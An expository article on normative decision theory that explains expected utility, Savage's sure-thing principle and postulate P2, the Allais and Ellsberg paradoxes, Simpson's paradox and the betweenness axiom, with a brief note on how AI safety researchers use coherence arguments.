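# Decomposability and the sure-thing principle as foundations for rational preference in AI agents

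## How choice under uncertainty is described

Decision theory studies how agents choose. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or an AI system. Normative decision theory asks what an agent's preferences should be when it doesn't know how things will turn out. The orthodox answer is expected utility theory, in which the agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each option, it multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds the results, then prefers the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that this is a minimal account of rationality, because it concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together and not which desires are appropriate.

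People also reason more simply, case by case. Someone who does not know whether an event will happen asks what to choose if it does and what to choose if it does not. If the answer is the same in both cases, they act on it. Must an agent that reasons soundly in this way also maximise expected utility?

The usual illustration of the sure-thing principle comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1988), in *The sure-thing principle*, an extract from his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. A businessman is considering buying a piece of property whose attractiveness depends on the outcome of the next presidential election. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Savage admitted that people can all too seldom settle a decision this way, but, apart from the assumption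 that an agent can rank its options, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance". Grant, Kajii and Polak, in *Decomposable Choice Under Uncertainty*, attribute the principle's appeal to the idea that an agent should be able to break a decision problem into parts and recombine them.

### States, events and acts

Savage describes problems like the businessman's in terms of states, events and acts. A *state* of the world is a description complete enough to determine what every available option would lead to. Exactly one state is true, and the agent does not know which. An *event* is a set of states, and it occurs if the true state belongs to it. An *act* is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state, which makes it a function from states to outcomes. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, suggest thinking of an act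 as a bet and of its outcomes as the payoffs. They point out that the states need not lie in the future, since a bet on a horse race that has already finished also fits the description if the bettor has not heard the result.

Savage gave no figures for the businessman. With some made-up ones, and with R for the event that the Republican wins, his problem looks like this:

| Act | Republican wins (R) | Democrat wins (not R) |
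|---|---|---|
| a: buy | gain of $40,000 | gain of $10,000 |
| b: do not buy | no gain | no gain |

The table is simplified. A full list of states would also cover interest rates, the condition of the roof and much else, and each cell would then contain a range of outcomes instead of one. Case-by-case reasoning is supposed to work with these ranges too, since learning who won the election removes only part of the businessman's uncertainty.

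By convention, each outcome in such a table must include everything the agent cares about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who likes lemonade better on hot days should list "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than "I drink lemonade" as an outcome, because how good the drink is depends on the weather. A second convention is that the agent's choice of act should not affect which state is true. The businessman's purchase will not change the election result, but a smoker who defines the states by how long she will live breaks this convention, because smoking changes how likely each state is.

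Savage's theory also requires the agent to rank far more acts than it could perform, because every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. The acts include *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state. Some are odd, such as an act that results in a wet walk whether or not it rains.

Work on this subject often builds a new act by splicing two others. Given two acts a and b and an event R, the *spliced act* (a on R, b elsewhere) agrees with a if R occurs and with b if it does not. *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans* (Grant, Roorda and Yang, 2022) uses notation that places the event as a subscript between the two acts, and *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) uses much the same notation. In the businessman's case, (a on R, b elsewhere) yields $40,000 under a Republican and nothing under a Democrat, while (b on R, a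 elsewhere) yields nothing under a Republican and $10,000 under a Democrat.

Splicing solves a problem in the businessman's reasoning. He compares buying with not buying on the assumption that the Republican wins, but "buying if the Republican wins" specifies only part of an act, because it leaves open what happens if the Democrat wins. The agent's preferences are over whole acts, so the theory can handle his comparison only once the rest is filled in, and how to do that is contentious. For instance, one can compare a with the spliced act (b on R, a elsewhere), which differs from a only if the Republican wins.

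### Preference and utility

The agent's preferences are a relation between acts. Write a ≽ b if the agent finds a at least as good as b. The agent strictly prefers a to b, written a ≻ b, if a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not; if both hold, it is indifferent between them. The two basic conditions are:

- Completeness: for any a and b, either a ≽ b or b ≽ a.
- Transitivity: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.

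Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent may do neither, which Thornley (2023) calls a preferential gap in *There are no coherence theorems*. He tests for a gap by slightly improving one option. If an agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding a bill to either pot will make the agent prefer it. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn after a dollar is added to the egg, and in that case they have a preferential gap. How much this matters depends partly on what a preference is. For economists who identify preference with choice, completeness follows almost automatically, since the agent must pick something. Most philosophers think of preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and on that view an agent might have no such judgement.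 Most of the results about case-by-case reasoning assume both completeness and transitivity.

A utility function u *represents* a set of preferences if u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a ≽ b. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. When they are, the agent can list the options from worst to best and number them. These numbers mean very little beyond their order, so averaging them is a mistake. Suppose one pair of prizes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. With an even chance of each prize, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. But if only the order counts, we can relabel the 5 as 10, which raises the second average to 5 and reverses the ranking. Expected utility therefore needs numbers that reflect the distances between outcomes as well as their order.

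### Lotteries, mixtures and expected utility

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. An act becomes a lottery once the agent assigns probabilities to the states. If the businessman gives the Republican a 0.6 chance of winning, buying is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of $40,000 and a 0.4 chance of $10,000. Economists often speak of choice under *risk* when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and of choice under *uncertainty* when the agent has to rely on its own beliefs.

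Lotteries can serve as prizes in other lotteries. For lotteries X and Z and a probability p, the *mixture* pX + (1−p)Z leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise, with the chances multiplied out to give one probability for each final prize. If X pays $100 on a fair coin toss and Z pays $40 for certain, their half-and-half mixture pays $100 with probability 1/4, $40 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4. Mixtures combine lotteries roughly as splices combine acts. The spliced act (a on R, b elsewhere) induces a mixture of the lottery that a yields given R and the lottery that b yields given that R does not occur, weighted by the probabilities that R does and does not occur.

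The *expected utility* of a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Lotteries also provide a way to measure u. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and unit of a temperature scale, but once those two values are set, the person's preferences determine the rest. If Amsterdam were instead set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4.

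The same formula applies to acts, using the agent's own probabilities for the states. Suppose the businessman's utilities are 0 for no gain, 4 for $10,000 and 9 for $40,000. Buying then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7. The Republican case contributes 5.4 and the Democratic case contributes 1.6. Expected utility is always a sum like this, with one term per event, so an act that does at least as well as another on every term does at least as well in total. Anyone who maximises expected utility therefore reasons soundly case by case. The hard question is whether anyone who reasons soundly case by case must maximise expected utility.

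### The independence axiom

The property of preferences that does most to single out expected utility is the *independence axiom*. It applies to lotteries: for all X, Y and Z and every probability p greater than 0 and less than 1,

X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.

Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose an agent chooses between lotteries X and Y before tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p. The agent gets the lottery it chose on heads and lottery Z on tails. Because the tails outcome is the same for either choice, independence requires the agent to rank the two mixtures as it would rank X and Y on their own.

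Textbooks and papers word the condition differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states only that if X ≽ Y, then the mixtures are ranked the same way, and Thornley states the corresponding conditional for strict preference. Given completeness, the two conditionals together are equivalent to the version above.

It is easy to check that expected utility satisfies the axiom. The expected utility of a mixture is the mixture of the expected utilities, so

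EU(pX + (1−p)Z) − EU(pY + (1−p)Z) = p[EU(X) − EU(Y)].

Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y also prefers a lottery that gives X with positive probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise. Expected utility satisfies this axiom because Z contributes equally to both mixtures and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves the difference between X and Y multiplied by p, which has the same sign as the original difference. Savage's postulate P2 is the counterpart of independence for acts, and it lets an agent comparing two acts ignore the states in which they agree.

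### Representation theorems and coherence arguments

A *representation theorem* shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a formula. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one for lotteries. They showed that an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y, which rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes. Savage's theorem starts from preferences over acts, with no probabilities given, and derives both a utility function and a single probability function over states. On the orthodox view, as Easwaran describes it in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, preferences over uncertain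 acts are fundamental and the two functions are a way of representing them.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are mathematical results, and they don't establish why anyone should satisfy the axioms. Thornley stresses that they contain no claim about losses to an agent who violates an axiom.

A *coherence argument* is an attempt to show that sufficiently capable agents will satisfy a given axiom. Its first premise is that an agent who violates the axiom will, in some situation, choose a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Its second premise is that sufficiently capable agents do not choose dominated strategies. The evidence for the first premise is usually a money pump, a series of choices in which the agent foreseeably pays for something it could have kept for free.

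Philosophers and AI safety researchers use these arguments differently. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the axioms as requirements of rationality. Thornley observes that AI safety researchers usually use the arguments to predict that advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. A person can accept that rationality requires the axioms and still doubt this prediction, for example because they think training may produce very capable systems that are not fully rational.

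The case for expected utility has two parts. Arguments about losses are supposed to establish the axioms, and a representation theorem then derives the expected utility formula from them. The theorem requires every axiom, so if the best arguments about losses support nothing stronger than case-by-case reasoning, they lead to expected utility only if case-by-case reasoning and the other axioms together imply independence (or, for acts, P2).

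### Decision trees

A table suits an agent who makes a single choice. Many arguments about losses involve several choices in a row, with new information arriving in between, and decision theorists represent these with a *decision tree*. The agent picks the branch at each *choice node*, and an uncertain event determines the branch at each *chance node*. A *plan*, or strategy, specifies what to pick at every choice node the agent might reach.

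Suppose the businessman can wait until after the election to decide whether to buy. His tree begins with a chance node, the election, and each result leads to a choice node where he either buys or does not. He has four plans: buy whoever wins, buy only if the Republican wins, buy only if the Democrat wins, or never buy. Each plan fixes an outcome in every state, so it is also an act. The first and last plans are a and b from the table, and the middle two are the spliced acts. If he has to decide before the election, the choice node comes before the chance node, and only a and b are available.

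The number of plans grows quickly with the number of possible pieces of news. With two options and twenty pieces of news, there are 2²⁰ plans, a little over a million. An agent that can settle each branch separately has to make only twenty choices, each between two options. An expected utility maximiser can do this because a plan's expected utility is a sum with one term per branch, so the plan with the largest term on every branch has the highest expected utility.

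An agent may prefer at the start to take one option at a later node, then choose a different one when it gets there. Ulysses, sailing home past the island of the sirens, would most like to hear them sing while he is free to move and then sail on to Ithaca. He knows that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he orders the crew to tie him to the mast. The song changes what Ulysses wants, but the same mismatch can arise for an agent whose tastes never change if its ranking of the options on one branch depends on what it would have received on another.

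## Savage's sure-thing principle and postulate P2 (1954)

Under Savage's postulate P2, an agent's ranking of two options on one branch cannot depend on what it would have received on another. Savage arrived at P2 from the businessman's reasoning, but P2 is stronger than that reasoning, and much of the later argument is about the difference.

### From the principle to the postulates

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of his 1954 book, stated the sure-thing principle in two parts, for two acts *a* and *b* and an event *R*. If a person would not prefer *b* to *a* knowing that *R* occurred, and would not prefer *b* to *a* knowing that it did not, then he does not prefer *b* to *a*. If he would also definitely prefer *a* to *b* in one of those cases, and does not regard that case as virtually impossible, then he definitely prefers *a* to *b*.

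Savage declined to make this principle a postulate. His formal theory contains states, outcomes, acts and a preference relation between acts, and none of these gives a meaning to "knowing that R occurred" or "virtually impossible". He thought the principle would be "mathematically useless" without further postulates about knowledge and possibility. He instead treated it as a loose idea that suggests formal postulates, and looked for a way to express "he would prefer a to b if he knew that R occurred" in terms of preferences between whole acts.

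Whatever that phrase means, he argued, it should not depend on what a and b give outside R. We may therefore change both acts outside R until they agree there, and ask which of the changed acts the person prefers. But any third act can supply the common outcomes, so there are many ways to make the change, and the test gives a single answer only if they all lead to the same ranking. P2 is the assumption that they do. For all acts a, b, c and d and every event R:

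(a on R, c elsewhere) ≽ (b on R, c elsewhere) if and only if (a on R, d elsewhere) ≽ (b on R, d elsewhere).

The *fillers* c and d complete the two acts outside R. P2 allowed Savage to define "a is at least as good as b given R" as the ranking that every filler produces. It also allowed him to define a *null* event, his formal stand-in for a virtually impossible one, as an event on which no change of outcomes matters to the agent. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, observe that the intended meaning of these definitions depends on P2. Using them to argue for P2 would therefore be circular, so Savage's case for it rests on the informal principle and on what readers ordinarily mean by knowing something.

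Savage also applied P2 to the businessman who waits for the election result. The businessman has four plans, since he can buy or not buy after either result. Savage showed that a best plan can include buying if a Republican wins exactly when buying is at least as good as not buying given a Republican win. The businessman can therefore decide what to do for each result separately, and it makes no difference whether he does so before or after the election.

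Savage's next postulate, P3, concerns outcomes. For all outcomes x and y, every act c and every event R that is not null:

x ≽ y if and only if (x on R, c elsewhere) ≽ (y on R, c elsewhere).

On the left, x and y stand for constant acts. P3 means that learning of an event never changes how the agent ranks outcomes. Savage considered an apparent exception. Someone about to go on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket and prefers the bathing suit, but would choose the racket if they learned that the picnic will not be near water. Savage replied that owning a bathing suit is not an outcome in his sense. Outcomes are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim, and the weather or the venue does not change how the person ranks those.

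The reply relies on the convention that an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, which creates a problem for constant acts. Pawitan and Lee mention health insurance, where the value of money depends on how ill the person is. One can preserve P3 by making "$1,000 while healthy" an outcome, but Savage's theory then requires a constant act that gives this outcome even in states where the person is ill.

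### The other postulates, and what P2 does among them

P1 is the assumption that preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining postulates are these:

| Postulate | Content |
|---|---|
| P4 | Which of two events an agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize. |
| P5 | The agent strictly prefers some outcome to some other. |
| P6 | If a ≻ b, one can divide the states into events so small that putting any given outcome into a or b on one of them leaves the preference intact. |
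| P7 | If an act is at least as good as every outcome another act might give, it is at least as good as that act; likewise if it is no better than any of them. |

P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Savage stated it for preferences given an event, and the table has the unconditional version. Pawitan and Lee give the resulting theorem that preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there are a unique probability over states and a bounded utility function such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The probability is finitely additive, which means the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up, but Savage did not require this for infinitely many events. It is also non-atomic, which means any event can be split in any proportion, and this requires an infinite set of states.

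Savage's theorem does not assume probabilities. He derived them from choices between bets. In his example, a person takes a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox, and we offer him a dollar if the egg he picks is good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. By P4, he would make the same choice if the prize were a penny.

The probabilities of non-overlapping events add. Numbers can therefore fit such comparisons only if the more probable of two events stays more probable when we add the same third event to both, provided the third event overlaps neither. P2 guarantees this. In an example from Pawitan and Lee, horses A, B and C run a race. One bet pays $100 if A wins and another pays $100 if B wins. Both pay nothing if C wins, so by P2 we can raise both payments in that case to $100, turning the bets into "A or C" and "B or C", without changing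 the ranking. An agent that prefers to bet on A over B must therefore prefer to bet on "A or C" over "B or C". Savage compared the added payment to a consolation prize that should not influence anyone's guess.

Savage's theorem needs P2 twice, first to represent the agent's comparisons of events by probabilities, and then to add up utilities across events using those probabilities.

### Two acts or four

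The businessman compares two acts, buying and not buying, while P2 involves four, because it relates the ranking of one pair of acts to the ranking of another. Pawitan and Lee conclude that Savage's example really illustrates dominance, the rule that an act that does better in every case is better overall. Baccelli and Hartmann show that P2 is also a dominance condition, but it uses a stronger reading of "does better in a case" than the businessman example needs.

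They call this condition D2. For two events, R and its complement, it holds if, for all acts a, b and c:

- whenever (a on R, c elsewhere) ≽ (b on R, c elsewhere)
- and (c on R, a elsewhere) ≽ (c on R, b elsewhere),
- a ≽ b.

The full version allows any finite number of events that together cover all the states, and adds that a ≻ b if one of the comparisons is strict. Given P1, D2 and P2 are equivalent. The two-event version above is enough for this equivalence, and the proof is short.

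Suppose P2 and both comparisons hold. In the first comparison, P2 lets us replace c with a outside R, which gives a ≽ (b on R, a elsewhere). In the second, P2 lets us replace c with b on R, which gives (b on R, a elsewhere) ≽ b. By transitivity, a ≽ b. With more than two events, we change a into b in the same way, one event at a time, and each step gives an act no better than the one before.

Now suppose D2 holds, and that (a on R, c elsewhere) ≽ (b on R, c elsewhere). We need to show that the ranking is the same with any other filler d. Let a′ be (a on R, d elsewhere) and b′ be (b on R, d elsewhere), and apply D2 to these two acts with c as the filler. On R, a′ agrees with a and b′ with b, so the first comparison is the one we assumed. Outside R, a′ and b′ are the same, so the second comparison is between an act and itself. D2 then gives a′ ≽ b′. Swapping c and d gives the converse, so P2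 holds.

The second half of the proof works because c can be any act, but the businessman had no such act in mind. To derive P2 from his reasoning, we have to read "I would buy if the Republican won" as a judgement that holds whatever he would receive if the Democrat won, including the proceeds of an unrelated venture. If c had to be one of the two acts being compared, the proof would fail because the first comparison would restate the conclusion a′ ≽ b′.

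P3 is also equivalent to a dominance condition that Baccelli and Hartmann call D3. It applies when the states can be divided into finitely many events such that a and b each give a single outcome on each event. If a's outcome is at least as good as b's on every event, then a ≽ b, and the preference is strict if a's outcome is also strictly better on some event that is not null. Savage proved the equivalence assuming P2, and Baccelli and Hartmann show that it holds without P2.

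D3 covers cases in which learning the event settles the outcome. D2 also covers cases in which the agent remains uncertain, as the businessman would be about interest rates and the roof after the election. Savage discussed an objection based on this difference. If two lotteries use the same tickets, and the second gives every ticket at least as large a cash prize, virtually nobody would prefer a ticket in the first. Critics did not find the same conclusion compelling when the prizes are themselves lottery tickets and the agent likes each prize in the second lottery at least as much as the corresponding prize in the first. Savage answered that a cash prize is to a large extent a lottery ticket too, since nobody knows what will become of a person who receives a thousand dollars.

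Savage was right that few prizes are free of uncertainty, but this does not establish P2. The critics doubted that an agent's ranking of two uncertain prizes must stay the same whatever surrounds them. A person can agree that cash is uncertain and still think surroundings matter more for some prizes than for others. Savage also suggested another reason for treating cash differently, though he had never heard anyone give it and did not endorse it: a larger sum is worth at least as much as a smaller one because its owner can quietly throw the difference away.

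Neither postulate implies the other. An agent whose ranking of outcomes varies with the state can satisfy P2 and violate P3. An agent that uses its own probabilities to turn acts into lotteries, then ranks the lotteries by some rule other than expected utility, can satisfy P3 and violate P2. Baccelli and Hartmann combine the two postulates in a single condition, which they propose as a formal version of the whole sure-thing principle. In their example, an Independent also stands for president. If the Republican wins, the businessman prefers the result of buying. He would rather not have bought if the Democrat wins, and would rather have bought if the Independent wins. Taking those two cases together, he favours buying when both options would give him the result of some other venture if the Republican wins. He can then conclude that he should buy, but he needs both postulates to do so. P3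 supports his judgement about the Republican case, and P2 supports his judgement about the other two taken together.

Baccelli and Hartmann also isolate what P2 adds to P3. Suppose act a is better than act b on one part of an event and worse on another, and the two acts have the same outcomes outside the event. P2 requires the agent to settle this trade-off the same way whatever those common outcomes are. Dominance over outcomes doesn't rank the acts, because neither is better throughout. They prove that a condition restricted to simple trade-offs of this kind can replace P2 in Savage's theorem, with the other postulates unchanged. The best-known challenge to P2 concerns such a trade-off.

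### Allais's gambles

In May 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put two choices to Savage over lunch at a symposium in Paris. In the version that is now standard, the prizes are $1 million and $5 million:

- Gamble 1 gives $1 million for certain. Gamble 2 gives $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01.
- Gamble 3 gives $1 million with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 gives $5 million with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing.

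Many people choose gamble 1 over gamble 2, because they don't think a chance at the larger fortune is worth a small chance of ending up with nothing. Many of the same people choose gamble 4 over gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and gamble 4 has the much larger prize. Savage, whose version in the book halves both prizes, made the same choices.

No utility function allows both. If an agent maximises expected utility, its preference for gamble 1 implies

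u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.89u(1M) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1M) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0). Its preference for gamble 4 implies

0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M), which contradicts the previous result.

To see the clash with P2 we need states. Savage realised the gambles with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random:

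| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Let E be the event that one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, which has probability 0.11. On E, gamble 1 agrees with gamble 3, and gamble 2 agrees with gamble 4. Outside E, gambles 1 and 2 both give $1 million, and gambles 3 and 4 both give nothing. The two choices differ only in this shared payoff outside E, so P2 requires anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 to prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

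Savage meant his postulates mainly as a standard by which to "police my own decisions for consistency", so the result troubled him. He granted that a person who keeps such preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. But he changed his mind when he looked at the table. If the draw yields one of tickets 12 to 100, his choice makes no difference. If it yields one of tickets 1 to 11, the question in both situations is whether he would exchange an outright gift of the smaller fortune for a ten-to-one chance of the larger. He found that he would not, so he kept his preference for gamble 1 and now preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4, though he was still drawn to his original choice. He believed he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly different, but then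 realizes that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for a car he already owned.

Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct Savage's reasoning. He prefers gamble 3 to gamble 4 assuming that E occurs, and finds them equally good assuming that it does not. Since E might occur, he prefers gamble 3. The philosopher John Broome doubts that people can reason from believing that rationality requires something to meeting the requirement. Dietrich and colleagues reply that this objection does not apply to Savage, because he reasons about the gambles and not about what rationality requires. They are less satisfied with his claim that preferring gamble 4 was an error. The table prompted him to compare a 0.01 chance of missing the fortune with no chance of missing it, whereas the original list of probabilities had prompted him to compare 0.90 with 0.89. Both his preference assuming E and his earlier preference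 for gamble 4 were immediate reactions to how the choice was presented, and he never explained why only one of them was a mistake.

Pawitan and Lee ask why Savage reversed his choice between gambles 3 and 4 and not the one between gambles 1 and 2, since P2 requires only that the two choices match. They think that giving up gamble 1 might have been more consistent. If ticket 1 paid nothing in gamble 1, gamble 2 would clearly be better. The real gamble 1 differs from this version on only one ticket in a hundred, and they take P6 to mean that such a small change should leave gamble 2 ahead. This argument is formally weak, because P6 requires only that some events be too small to affect a preference, and a one-in-a-hundred ticket need not be among them. The cautious choice of gamble 1 is also consistent with expected utility. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 10 for $1 million and 10.5 for $5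 million, gamble 1 beats gamble 2 by 10 to 9.95, and gamble 3 beats gamble 4 by 1.1 to 1.05. Savage's revised preferences are coherent, but so are preferences for gambles 2 and 4, and P2 gives no reason to choose one pair over the other.

A defender of Allais's choices can also reject Savage's statement that both situations amount to the same question. Someone who picks gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, while someone who picks gamble 4 and draws ticket 1 would most likely have left with nothing anyway. If that difference matters to the agent, its preference on E reasonably depends on what happens outside E. A defender of P2 may answer that disappointment at losing the certain million belongs in the description of the outcome. The two zeros in the column for ticket 1 then stand for different outcomes, and the choices no longer violate P2. But a theory excludes very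 little if its defenders can redescribe the outcomes in this way after every counterexample. Savage warned that such reinterpretations can be so strained that they save the theory only by making it tautological.

The ticket table also shows which tickets give which outcomes, whereas Allais's question mentioned only probabilities. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests shifting the dispute from independence to transitivity and the reduction principle, under which preferences between uncertain acts depend only on the probabilities they give to outcomes. An agent that rejects the reduction principle could follow P2 when it sees the tickets and still make Allais's choices when it sees only the probabilities.

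### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's choices are compatible with ordinary probabilities, since everyone agrees on the chances. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described choices that are not. An urn contains 90 balls: 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
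| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 because they know that a third of the balls are red, and bet 4 to bet 3 because they know that two thirds are black or yellow. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, and the second pair differs from the first only in paying $100 instead of nothing for yellow. These preferences therefore violate P2, as a bettor's would in the horse race if adding a prize for horse C reversed his preference between A and B.

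These choices also rule out any single probability for black. A person who ranks the bets by their chance of winning $100 would choose bet 1 only if they thought red more probable than black, and bet 4 only if they thought red less probable than black. An agent is *probabilistically sophisticated* if it ranks acts only by the lotteries they induce under some subjective probability. People who make Allais's choices can meet this definition, but those who make Ellsberg's cannot. Results about case-by-case reasoning that assume probabilistic beliefs therefore don't apply to people who make Ellsberg's choices.

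Savage's theory treats the unknown mix of black and yellow like a known chance. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regards this as an argument by analogy between the decision at hand and a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be more convincing in some problems than others, and where it is weak, a different kind of argument for a decision may be better. On this view, someone who prefers to bet on known proportions need not be making a mistake that P2 would correct.

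### When the act changes the odds

Even the businessman's simple reasoning can fail if his choice influences the event he reasons about. Suppose the election is for mayor of his town, and buying the property would help the Democrat. With invented utilities:

| Act | Republican wins | Democrat wins |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 9 | 4 |
| Do not buy | 8 | 3 |

Buying the property is better whichever candidate becomes mayor. But suppose the Republican has a 0.9 chance of winning if the businessman does not buy and only a 0.1 chance if he does. Buying then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.5, and not buying has 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, so the businessman should not buy.

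The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and, later, the computer scientist Judea Pearl made explicit that the principle is valid only when the act does not change the probability of the event. Savage's framework meets this condition because an act in it cannot affect which state is true. In the mayoral case, the states must therefore specify how the election would go under each choice. One such state is "the Republican wins only if I do not buy", where buying yields 4 and not buying yields 8. Buying no longer does better in every state, so neither P2 nor P3 implies that it is the better choice.

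A statistical correlation between act and event is not enough to break the principle, as a case of Simpson's paradox shows. Take these made-up recovery figures:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 9 of 10 recovered | 72 of 90 recovered |
| Women | 27 of 90 recovered | 2 of 10 recovered |
| All | 36 of 100 recovered | 74 of 100 recovered |

The drug has a higher recovery rate among men (90% against 80%) and among women (30% against 20%), but a lower one overall. In 1972 the statistician Colin Blyth offered such reversals as a counterexample to the sure-thing principle. Pearl (2016) answers that they concern events we passively observe, such as finding that a person smokes, and not deliberate actions. Unlike actions, observations help to predict the outcome without changing it. In the table, learning that a patient took the drug makes it more likely that the patient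 is a woman, and the women recovered less often, but giving a patient the drug does not change the patient's sex. If those who took the drug and those who did not differ only in their mix of men and women, a doctor who would give it to a man and also to a woman should give it to a patient whose sex she does not know. If the groups were instead patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, the drug might move patients from one group to the other, and the doctor could not rely on the comparison within each group.

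## Betweenness and utility that depends on the prospect (1983–1991)

Like P2, the independence axiom brings in a third option: an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, whatever Z is. Suppose instead that Z has to be one of the two lotteries under comparison. If Z is X, the first mixture is simply X, and the axiom requires X to be better than a mixture of X and Y. If Z is Y, the second mixture is simply Y, and the axiom requires the mixture of X and Y to be better than Y. This restricted form of independence is *betweenness*. For every p greater than 0 and less than 1:

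- If X ≻ Y, then X ≻ pX + (1−p)Y ≻ Y.
- If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it is also indifferent between each of them and pX + (1−p)Y.

A mixture is therefore never better than the better of its two parts nor worse than the worse one.

Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, credits the betweenness axiom to the economist Soo Hong Chew, who built a theory on it in 1983. Dekel replaces independence with betweenness, keeps the other axioms for lotteries roughly the same, and derives the form of the agent's preferences. He finds betweenness appealing as a norm, and it allows Allais's choices.

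His other reasons concern the problems caused by liking or disliking mixtures for their own sake, tastes that betweenness excludes. Proofs that games have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, rely on players being willing to randomise. A player who thinks a mixture worse than each of its parts will not randomise. An agent that thinks a mixture better than each of its parts will want to toss a coin to decide between them, and will want to toss again once it sees how the coin landed. Dekel cites a result by the economist Jerry Green that choices over time are consistent exactly when the agent has no such taste for mixtures.

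### The probability triangle

We can describe any lottery over three fixed prizes by the probabilities of the worst and best prizes, since the middle prize gets the remaining probability. If we plot the probability of the worst prize on the horizontal axis and the probability of the best on the vertical axis, the lotteries fill a triangle. The origin represents getting the middle prize for certain, the right-hand corner the worst prize, and the top corner the best. Lotteries improve as we move up or to the left. An *indifference curve* joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good.

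Gul and Lantto (1990) use the triangle to compare theories in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, whose main theorem relates betweenness to decision trees. The mixtures of two lotteries form the line segment between them. If an agent satisfies betweenness and is indifferent between the two lotteries, it is indifferent among all the lotteries on the segment, so its indifference curves are straight lines.

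Independence also makes the lines parallel. Take two equally good lotteries and mix each with the same Z in the same proportion. By independence the two mixtures are equally good, and the segment that joins them is a shorter copy of the original segment, pointing in the same direction. For an expected utility maximiser every line has the slope

[u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(middle)].

Under betweenness, indifference lines may have different slopes, but they cannot cross inside the triangle, because a lottery at the crossing would be as good as two lotteries that are not equally good.

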